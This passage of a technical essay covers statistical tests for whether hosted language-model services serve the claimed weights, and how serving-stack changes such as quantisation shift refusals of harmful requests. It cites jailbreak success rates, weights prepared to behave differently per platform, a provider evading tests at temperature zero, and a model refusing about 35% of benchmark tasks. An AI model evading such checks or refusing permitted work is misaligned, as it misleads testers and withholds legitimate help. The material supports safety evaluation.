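*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats testing a hosted service as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples could have come from the same distribution. The tester runs the published weights locally, collects the same number of replies to a fixed set of prompts from the local model and the service, and measures the distance between the two sets of replies.

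The distance depends on a similarity k, the share of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character:

MMD = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the service's set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two local replies match at 20% of positions on average, as do two replies from the service, but a local reply and a service reply match at only 18.5%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.03. If the local system and the service ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

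The tester can use a shuffling test, as for refusal rates, to check whether chance could produce such a distance, this time moving replies between the two sets. Drawing extra pairs of sets from the local model instead takes more computation but can make the test more sensitive.

Matching by position is crude, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it, but it still needed fewer replies than the four alternatives Gao and colleagues tried. They tested it on five Mistral and Llama models, which continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia at temperature 1. With ten replies per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32.

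In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one company's service for one model) from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They flagged eleven endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from Meta's weights, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may have swapped the model, but a simpler possibility is that it ran the right weights at a lower temperature than the one requested. In three published samples, its service gave a book the same publisher and year each time, while the local model's answers varied. A lower temperature could have this effect.

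These results are more than two years old, so they are no guide to the same companies today. They do show how little a pass proves. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

### Later black-box tests

Much of the later work tries to make such tests cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token with its log-probabilities. On a set of small, known changes, it scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Monitoring would cost an estimated $0.14 a year instead of $146, cheap enough to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. But the method compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't catch a fault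 present from the start. It also needs log-probabilities, which many services don't provide. Chauvin and colleagues' border-input method needs only the output text, and they report costs 30 times lower than with existing methods.

A company could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests a tester needs to catch this:

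m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its replies reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If ε is 10%, q is 20% and δ is 5%, the tester needs about 150 requests. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of the same model, how easily the test could detect it depended on the model and the prompts, so no single number of requests is enough for every case.

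In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test for model substitution by asking about facts that a model barely knows, because a model often repeats the same wrong answer, such as the wrong founding year for a small town. Their test caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field. With only 16 controls, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 21%, which would produce about six false alarms among 28 endpoints. The seven cases therefore need further checks before anyone accuses a company.

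*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses even less text, identifying models from how often they give each one-token answer. This is possible because models give some answers more often than others, such as particular numbers when asked for a random one.

False alarms are hard to avoid because honest companies serve the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore describes a test that allows for a range of legitimate set-ups instead of a single reference. The test met its false-alarm limit on all 26 unmodified endpoints. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a substitute that handled 10% of traffic.

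A safety tester can use harmful requests as prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) includes prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench when it applies Model Equality Testing to "shadow APIs", which resell access to other companies' models. It warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify that the reseller serves the model faithfully.

### Moonshot AI's vendor verifier

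Some developers check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests involving tools to each vendor and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service. It checks only whether the model called a tool and whether the call had the required format. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* lets other testers run a similar check with the public half of the requests.

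The main measure is the F1 score, which is equivalent to:

F1 = 2 × (requests where both called a tool) / (vendor's calls + official calls)

Moonshot first ran its own service several times to see how much the score varied. For K2 Thinking at temperature 1, the official service scored only about 76% against itself, so Moonshot accepts vendors that score above 73%. For K2 0905 at temperature 0.6, the average was 84% and the threshold is 80%. The latest vendor results in the project's repository are from November 15, 2025, and include these:

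| Model | Service | Tool calls | F1 score | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,958 | about 76% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | at least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | at least 73% | 84.63% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot AI | 1,274 | about 84% | 100% |
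| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Two of the 11 outside vendors fell below the threshold for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 for K2 0905. NovitaAI missed it by less than a point, which is weak evidence of a fault. The evidence is stronger for the other two vendors, and the counts imply that Chutes called tools too often and Nebius too rarely. Chutes called a tool on about 1,912 of the 1,958 requests where Moonshot's service did, but also on about 1,745 others. Nebius failed to call one on about 789 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot's service did. Something in Chutes' setup probably made the model more likely to call tools, while Nebius may have blocked tool calls or failed to recognise them.

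The format scores depend heavily on the serving program. For K2 0905, four vendors scored between 71.9% and 72.9%, close to the 73.13% that Moonshot measured for SGLang and not far below vLLM's 76.00%. These vendors may have been running one of the two programs unmodified. Moonshot advises vendors to force tool calls into the required format, which can raise this score without changing the weights.

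The official service's behavior also depends on code outside the weights. The service renames the IDs of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, because badly formed IDs can lead the model to write new ones that software can't read. A vendor that loaded the right weights but skipped this step could perform worse than the official service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the first results with an ordinary installation of vLLM 0.11.0 as "broken", while Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls without a format error.

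Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong decoding settings caused many of the odd scores users had reported, so the new verifier first checks that a service enforces the correct settings. It then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test requires long answers because short ones can hide cache bugs and damage from quantisation. The announcement gives scores only for Kimi's own service, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, but Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of vendors. None of the tests measures refusals.

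### Checking a provider's tokens with DiFR

A tester who has the weights can check each token of a reply instead of comparing sets of replies. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that sampling is only random until the seed is known. Many serving programs add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each logit ℓᵢ and pick the token with the highest total:

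zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

A provider and a tester who use the same seed and sampling code get the same random numbers. The tester gives the provider's finished reply to a trusted copy of the model, which can process it in one pass. The score for each token is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider chose.

In the lock example, "Sorry" had a logit of 21.40 and "First" had 21.35. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.30 and 0.90. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 21.70 and 22.25, so the trusted copy picks "First". If the provider picked "Sorry", the score is 0.55. If the second random number were 0.36, the totals would be 21.70 and 21.71, and the score for "Sorry" would be only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain.

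The tester averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on various GPUs. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly, so a small fault takes many tokens to detect. These are the detection scores for Qwen3 30B, the hardest of the three models tested (again, 0.5 is guessing):

| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
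| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit (FP8) key-value cache | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

If the tester can accept false alarms on only 1% of honest batches, the score at 300 tokens falls to 0.977 for 4-bit weights and 0.587 for the FP8 cache. Both scores still reach 1 with 10,000 tokens. A second version of the method compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, but the provider has to record and send the activations.

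The method also depends on which serving setups the tester counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3 30B on transformers with unchanged weights, it averaged a higher score (0.06) than the 4-bit version did on vLLM (0.05). They left the transformers runs out of their main results for this model because the differences were too large to treat as noise. A company that served the original weights with transformers could therefore fail a test based on vLLM.

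At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, so a tester can check a public service without sharing a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was between those of the researchers' local BF16 model and a version with an FP8 cache, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the FP8 model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

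### Routing services

Many customers reach these companies through a router, which can be faster than using the developer's own service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 produced about 90% more tokens per second through a router than through the official service. But the router may send two identical requests to different companies.

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured the effect on a simple task. They used the router OpenRouter to classify the ideology of sentences from British political manifestos 100 times each, with eight models and 33 providers. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed at temperature zero.

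The lowest figure is less alarming than it looks, because a sentence passes only if all 100 of its labels are identical. If each classification had a 1% chance of coming out differently, only about 37% of sentences would pass (0.99^100). For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual providers, so keeping to one provider is sensible but won't remove the noise.

The gap can be much larger for harmful requests. A 2026 forum post, *the name is not the model*, reports a test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 100 requests from AdvBench and a system prompt that told the model to be as helpful as possible. Model graders judged 57% of replies harmful through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's own interface. By a stricter measure that looked for an explicit tag, the compliance rate for one dated version on OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. The test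 covered one model and a small set of prompts, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. The weights are also secret, so there is no reference to test against.

### What a failed test leaves open

If a service fails one of these tests, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the tester knows that its replies have a different distribution from the reference's on those prompts at that time. The tester still doesn't know why, but can try to narrow down the cause:

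| Possible cause | What the tester can try |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Compare the service with local 8-bit and 4-bit copies |
| A changed template or system prompt | Check the reported number of prompt tokens, and run older templates locally |
| Different sampling settings | Repeat the test at temperature zero, and check for hidden penalties |
| Other weights | Ask obscure factual questions, and compare the answers with those of other models |
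| A fault in the server | Look for failures that depend on prompt length or time of day, and report them to the company |

These checks give clues rather than proof. A service that resembles a 4-bit copy may be running the original weights on different software, as the transformers result shows. Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify the calculation, but one method Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even proof that the service runs the right weights would not reveal a system prompt the company had added.

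A failed test doesn't show that refusals have changed either. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their programming scores differed. To find out whether refusals have changed, the tester needs to send harmful requests, run paired tests on the safety labels, and repeat the tests on different days in case the service has changed.

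## Deciding whether a difference matters for safety

An implementation fault and a change in safety behaviour can each occur without the other, so a comparison of two stacks has four possible results:

| | Safety behaviour did not change | Safety behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | A working server words its replies about Richard Feynman in 80 ways | Batching changes a few borderline decisions in vLLM |
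| Fault | Ollama's extra start-of-text token lowers Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score | A server drops the system prompt that tells the model to refuse |

Pape and colleagues found that removing Ollama's extra token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 8.34 points, yet the model's jailbreak success rate was the same on all six programs. The DeepSeek model also received the token, and its jailbreak results did differ between programs. A fault that doesn't affect one model's refusals may affect another's, so the tester should have it repaired whether or not it changes the refusals of the model being tested.

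In Kadadekar's batching example, ordinary rounding changed the decisions, so there was no fault to repair. Changes without a known fault can also be large, as with the 4-bit versions whose refusal rates fell by more than 50 points. The operator then has to change something other than the code, for example by choosing another format or adding a filter.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A hypothetical server that cut off the beginning of long conversations to save memory would lose those instructions, and the model would probably give more harmful answers even if every kernel computed correctly.

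Sometimes the tester can't determine whether there is a fault, especially with a hosted service, but this is no reason to delay a warning. If a service reliably gives harmful answers that the reference refuses to give, its users are at risk whatever the cause.

### Harmful answers that every stack gives

A flip between refusal and compliance isn't always a safety problem. If one stack explains how to pick a lock and another refuses, neither reply does much harm. Even when a request is plainly malicious, a flip from refusal to compliance matters less if the reply is useless. CAISI found that the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies to malicious hacking requests. Testers should therefore read the replies as well as count the labels.

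Different stacks can also give the same harmful answer. On ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 messages. If every other stack gave the same result, a differential test would find no difference and miss the problem. Jailbreaks worked on the DeepSeek model at least 42.9% of the time on every program that Pape and colleagues tried. An operator who switched to the program with the lowest rate would still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

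How much a flip matters also depends on who can change the stack. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, and it treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. An attacker who runs the model therefore gains little from a stack that flips a few refusals. The same flips matter more on a public service, where users can't alter the weights.

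Pape and colleagues note in their review of related work that people can prepare weights to behave differently on different platforms. Agreement among the tested stacks therefore does not show that untested stacks will behave the same way.

### Which stack should the evaluation describe?

The three main proposals for dealing with variation between stacks are to test the exact stack users get, to fix one deterministic stack for all tests, or to report the range of results across several stacks.

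Kadadekar argues for testing the exact stack, including its batch setting and kernels. The tester would check quantisation first, because its effect is usually larger, then batching, then particular neighbouring requests. Testing the exact stack is the most direct way to find out what users will see. It also makes sense because the result of Kadadekar's kernel experiment may not hold elsewhere. The experiment covered only small models on one version of vLLM and one type of chip.

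Few evaluators know which stack users will get. For an open-weight model, three programs, three chips and three number formats already make 27 stacks. Testing each one with the 1,870 prompts needed for a good chance of seeing a rare flip would take about 50,000 replies. A company can test its own service more easily, but it has to repeat the test at busy and quiet times because its batches and caches change from minute to minute.

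A deterministic stack takes less compute to test because it needs only one run. Its main drawback is that it fixes one arbitrary outcome without making the model more robust. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 harmful requests are near-ties, and that any given stack has an independent 50% chance of complying with each. One deterministic stack might comply with the same 4 every time, which would look stable, but about 98% of other correct stacks would comply with anywhere from 2 to 8. If the deterministic stack were served to the public, users could no longer get a different answer by resending a request, but they could still try changing a word.

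Supporters of determinism can reply that it makes faults traceable. If a server repeats 4,000 replies exactly and then changes 30 of them after an update, the update must be responsible. On an ordinary server that changes about 20 replies between any two runs, 30 changes could easily be chance. Pape and colleagues ask developers to provide a slower deterministic mode for such debugging and validation. The objection and the reply are both right, because a deterministic stack is very good for finding bugs but can be misleading for estimating how often users get harmful answers.

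Reporting a range makes the variation visible. Pape and colleagues suggest that, where feasible, benchmark organisers run both a reference implementation and a fast serving program and publish the difference. They also want researchers to report variation within one program separately from differences between programs, because repeating a run can't reveal an error that occurs every time.

A range tends to widen as the tester adds stacks, so a range from three stacks isn't comparable with one from ten. It can also mix faults with permitted variation, as the 16.60-point gap in mathematics scores did. And it can be too narrow to show how many requests are affected. Suppose that three stacks each comply with 10 of 500 harmful requests. If all three comply with the same 7, and each also complies with 3 that the others refuse, the range is 2.0% to 2.0%, but 16 requests get a harmful answer from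 at least one stack. Publishing the result for every prompt would reveal this.

A company deciding whether to release an update should test the stack its users will get. It can use a deterministic mode to investigate anything suspicious. An evaluator of open weights learns more from testing a range of stacks, as long as it repairs known faults first and names every stack. Both should choose their stacks before seeing any results. Pape and colleagues point out that someone could otherwise improve a score by picking a favourable program, though they found no evidence that researchers do this deliberately.

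### What European rules require when the stack changes

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules on re-evaluation. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

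The chapter doesn't mention quantisation or serving software by name. Its introduction does ask developers to consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, because these can affect how well safeguards work. Whether a new stack requires a new assessment depends on more general conditions:

| Situation | What the developer has to do |
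|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point that the developer has defined | Run lighter tests, which can be automated |
| Something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Carry out a full risk assessment and update the model's safety report |
| A deliberate change to the model is the reason for that update | Finish both before releasing the change |
| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions |

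A routine kernel update would probably not require a full assessment, but a new 4-bit version that refused far fewer dangerous requests probably would, because a material change in the model's "propensities" is one of the listed grounds. The chapter gives no figure for what counts as material. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its analysis of the Code that the full process applies before a new release or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one".

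A developer can't know whether a stack change is material without testing it. The lighter tests are well suited to this, but developers choose their own triggers for them, and the chapter's examples include training compute and user access but not a change of number format. The safety report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold. A careful developer could include new number formats and serving programs both as triggers for the lighter tests and in the report's list of conditions.

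Developers can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, but this exemption could be misleading for quantised models. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A quantised model could easily meet this condition because quantisation often makes a model slightly less capable, but it might also refuse less often. Another condition rules out differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. This condition covers only known differences, so the exemption is safe only if the developer has looked for them by testing refusals.

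Under the European Commission's standards for evaluations under the Code, developers can show that their results are sound by disclosing the test environment and rerunning evaluations under different conditions. They can show that the results apply outside the test by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Comparing two serving stacks, with control runs, would provide evidence for both.

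The rules are much weaker for other companies that modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Quantising a model of 100 billion weights might involve running a million tokens of sample text through it. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold. A third party that publishes a 4-bit version would therefore normally have no duty under these rules to repeat the safety tests, however much the model's refusals changed.

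Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that later development by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If the original developer makes the 4-bit version, the developer's existing duties should therefore extend to it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

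### What developers and governments test

In recent system cards, developers already report safety results for more than one configuration of a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. In a later card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved its handling of such requests. These comparisons cover safeguards and system prompts, but developers could report results for different number formats and serving programs in the same way.

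Government evaluators have to choose between downloading the weights and using a hosted service. CAISI downloaded the weights for Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models and used hosted interfaces for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In its safeguard tests, the American models had the filters that the public gets, while the Chinese models had no added filters, to match what people would get if they ran the weights themselves. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between those two options, but it doesn't show how the weights alone would compare, because the American models were tested as complete services.

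Downloading the weights makes it easier to find the source of a behaviour. In an earlier study of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found censorship on political topics. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, the weights were running locally, so the censorship appeared to be part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's service. A test through the service alone could not have distinguished censorship in the model from a filter.

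However, the weights aren't always available in time. UK AISI and CAISI give July 16, 2026 as the release date of Kimi K3, with its weights due by July 27. Until the weights were out, anyone who wanted to test the model needed a hosted service or private access.

Hosted tests can also mix the work of several models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks when evaluators ran it on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks. The service switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through the refused tasks and recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the reply. The evaluators therefore separated the tasks that Fable 5 had answered alone from those in which Opus 4.8 had written some or all of the response. A tester who read only the replies could have mistaken Opus 4.8's behaviour for Fable 5's.

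For a safety evaluation, it makes sense to test both the downloaded weights, which run without a company's filters, and the hosted service its customers use, when possible. If only the service refuses a request, a filter or system prompt may be responsible, and people who download the weights won't have that protection.

### A worked decision: moving from BF16 to FP8

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company serves an open-weight model to the public in BF16 and wants to move to FP8, which would halve the memory needed for the weights. The serving program, chips and prompts will stay the same. Before testing anything, the company writes down what it will do with each result:

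| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| There is evidence of an implementation fault | Repair it and test again |
| There is no such evidence, but compliance with harmful requests could have risen by 0.5 points or more | Re-evaluate: repeat the full safety evaluation in FP8 before any release |
| There is no such evidence, and any rise is very likely below 0.5 points | Release |

The company decides whether a difference matters by comparing the upper end of the 95% interval for the net change with a limit of 0.5 percentage points. Statistics can't determine that limit, so the company has to judge how much harm is acceptable. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a day and the test set is representative, a rise of 0.5 points means 50 more harmful answers a day. Because some answers are much worse than others, the company also investigates any new answer that gives detailed help with a very dangerous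 request, whatever the net change.

It then sends 4,000 harmful requests to each version, using greedy decoding. The replies are labelled by both a pattern search and a language model. Two people read every pair of replies for which the labels from either method differ, without knowing which version produced which reply.

| Comparison | Reported changes | Real flips | Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal |
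|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 before and after a restart | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BF16 on a quiet and a busy server | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| BF16 and FP8 | 61 | 34 | 25 | 9 |

The move to FP8 flips 34 decisions, far more than either control run. The direction is worrying too, because a split of 25 to 9 gives p = 0.009 on McNemar's test. Compliance has risen by 16 requests in 4,000, or 0.4 points, and the 95% interval is:

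0.4 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(25 + 9 − 16²/4,000) / 4,000 ≈ 0.4 ± 0.29

The true rise could therefore be as high as 0.69 points, so the company can't release this version. To choose between repair and a full re-evaluation, it needs to know whether the format or a faulty kernel caused the flips.

The engineers make a simulated FP8 version to separate the effect of the format from the effect of how the server runs it. The simulated version differs from BF16 on 13 decisions, 7 towards compliance and 6 towards refusal. The real FP8 version differs from the simulated one on 27, with 21 towards compliance. Most of the shift therefore comes from how the server runs FP8, not from the format. A layer-by-layer comparison gives an error ratio of about 6 in one attention component, where correct components stay near 1. The engineers find that the kernel uses the wrong scale for the last few tokens of some prompts.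 After they correct the scale, the ratio falls to 1.1.

The engineers used the original requests to find the bug, so the company tests the repaired version on 4,000 new ones. It finds 14 real flips, 8 towards compliance and 6 towards refusal (p = 0.79). A control run on the new requests flips 4. FP8 still changes more decisions than ordinary variation does, as a coarser format normally would, but the net rise in compliance is only 0.05 percentage points, with an upper limit of 0.23. On 4,000 science questions, the faulty version changed 70 answers and the repaired version changes 41, so the fault had affected ordinary answers as well as refusals.

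The total is now within the company's limit, but one of the 8 new harmful answers contains working ransomware. BF16 refused this request in the greedy test. The company samples 200 replies to it from each version at the temperature its service uses. BF16 writes the ransomware 92 times (46%) and FP8 writes it 102 times (51%). The 5-point difference is about one standard error, so there is no clear evidence that FP8 makes this answer more likely.

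The samples show that the current BF16 service has been giving this answer nearly half the time, although it refused in the greedy test. The company would need a filter for such requests even if it stayed with BF16, so it adds one to the BF16 service at once, checks that the filter also works with FP8, and then releases the FP8 version with the filter.
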